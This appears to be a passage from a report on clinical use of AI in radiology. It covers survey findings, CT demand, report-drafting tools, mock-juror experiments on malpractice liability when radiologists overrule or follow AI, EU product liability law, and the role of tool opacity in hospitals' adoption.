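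A survey at a Korean hospital shows how much convenience matters. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, received replies from 63% of the hospital's doctors, a much higher response rate than in the European surveys. The AI ran on every adult chest X-ray, and doctors could see its result by scrolling down from the original image. Radiologists said they consulted it in 83% of cases and thought it shortened their reading time, but only 13 of them completed the survey and nobody measured their reading times.

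AI can also create work outside the reading room, because a suspicious chest X-ray usually leads to a CT. Some trusts in the NHS programme sent more patients for follow-up and others sent fewer, and the evaluators could not establish why. Results were better where CT scanners were not already overbooked. Where they are, finding a possible cancer a day earlier may only move the patient into the CT queue sooner. Ramsay and colleagues expect hospitals to adjust their tools' thresholds early on to control demand for CTs, so the number of scanners can affect which X-rays the AI flags as abnormal.

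Software that helps write reports may save more time. A co-founder of Rad AI told the magazine that reporting had taken up 75–80% of a radiologist's day. The company's tool, which drafts a report's conclusion from the radiologist's dictation, reportedly saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Both figures come from the seller, and the first is well above the Royal College of Radiologists' estimate for UK consultants.

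### What a radiologist risks by overruling the AI

A missed diagnosis can be expensive. US radiology malpractice payments averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently keep the AI's findings on the stored images. A patient's lawyer could later show a jury a finding that the radiologist dismissed.

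Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how jurors might react. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality, which in one case was a brain bleed.

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case involved no AI | Just over 56% |
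| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Participants saw the mistake as much worse when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. It helped the defence if the AI had made the same error, especially when participants knew that such errors happen. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, which could weaken these effects.

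Court cases also give a distorted view of decisions to overrule the AI. A radiologist may correctly dismiss hundreds of false marks and none of those patients will sue, but the one dismissed mark that turns out to be cancer may end up in court. Radiologists who want to avoid being sued therefore have a reason to act on doubtful marks, even though this means more unnecessary scans and biopsies.

Following a wrong AI seems to carry less risk, though the best evidence concerns drug treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier US experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Participants read about a cancer patient harmed after a doctor chose either a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, then rated how reasonable the decision was from 1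 to 7.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give it | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Give the other dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | Give it | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | Give the other dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

For either dose, all three groups rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The patient was harmed in every version, so agreeing with the AI protected the doctor somewhat even when its advice turned out badly.

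In both the US and Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. US juries choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German judges rely heavily on an independent expert whom the court appoints. The experiment's results for German physicians suggest that such experts would be no harsher than a jury on a doctor who follows AI.

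Neither system excuses a radiologist because the software was wrong. In the EU, national law still governs malpractice, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, a patient injured by a defective tool can claim against its maker without proving negligence, and a court can presume the defect if the technology is too complex for the patient to prove it. This could help patients harmed by an opaque tool, but they can still sue the radiologist who signed the report.

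Radiologists can reduce their malpractice risk by reviewing scans twice. In an experiment with 282 mock jurors, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, nearly 75% blamed a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once. Only 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. But a second review takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

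Legal issues ranked second among the barriers in the European survey, but fear of lawsuits can also make staff want AI. Some staff in the Edinburgh study wanted the nodule software because they hoped it would prevent claims over missed nodules, though they had no direct evidence that it would.

### How much of the non-use does opacity explain?

Opacity explains little of the delay before radiologists can use a tool. The NHS trusts still waiting in June 2025 had funding and had asked to take part. The evaluation attributes the delays to contracts, approvals, IT and a shortage of staff time. Opacity was also not among the main barriers in the 2024 survey, though the researchers may not have offered it as an answer.

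Many users manage without knowing how a tool works. The Swedish staff seemed relatively unconcerned about the "black box" and trusted their tool because it had performed well. Users of the nodule software examined its output closely but did not necessarily understand how it worked. But most people interviewed in these studies worked in hospitals that had already adopted AI, so the studies would have missed any hospital that rejected it because nobody could explain how it worked.

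After installation, opacity worsens several of the other problems. A hospital that cannot inspect a tool's reasoning has to rely on performance tests, which are expensive and often missing. A radiologist who cannot see why the tool marked a spot has to look again, and in the example above those second looks take 40 minutes a day. If the hospital pays for the software but leaves no time for checking, the radiologist can work late, accept doubtful marks, or dismiss them at a glance, as the hurried breast radiologists at Urbanside did. Dismissing a mark at a glance is also the hardest of the three to defend in court if the mark was a cancer.

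Better explanations would remove only part of the work of checking the AI's findings. Radiologists would still have to judge whether a finding was real, as they did in the experiments on heatmaps and written reasons. Fewer false marks would save them more time, and so would a staffing plan that counts checking as part of reading the scan.
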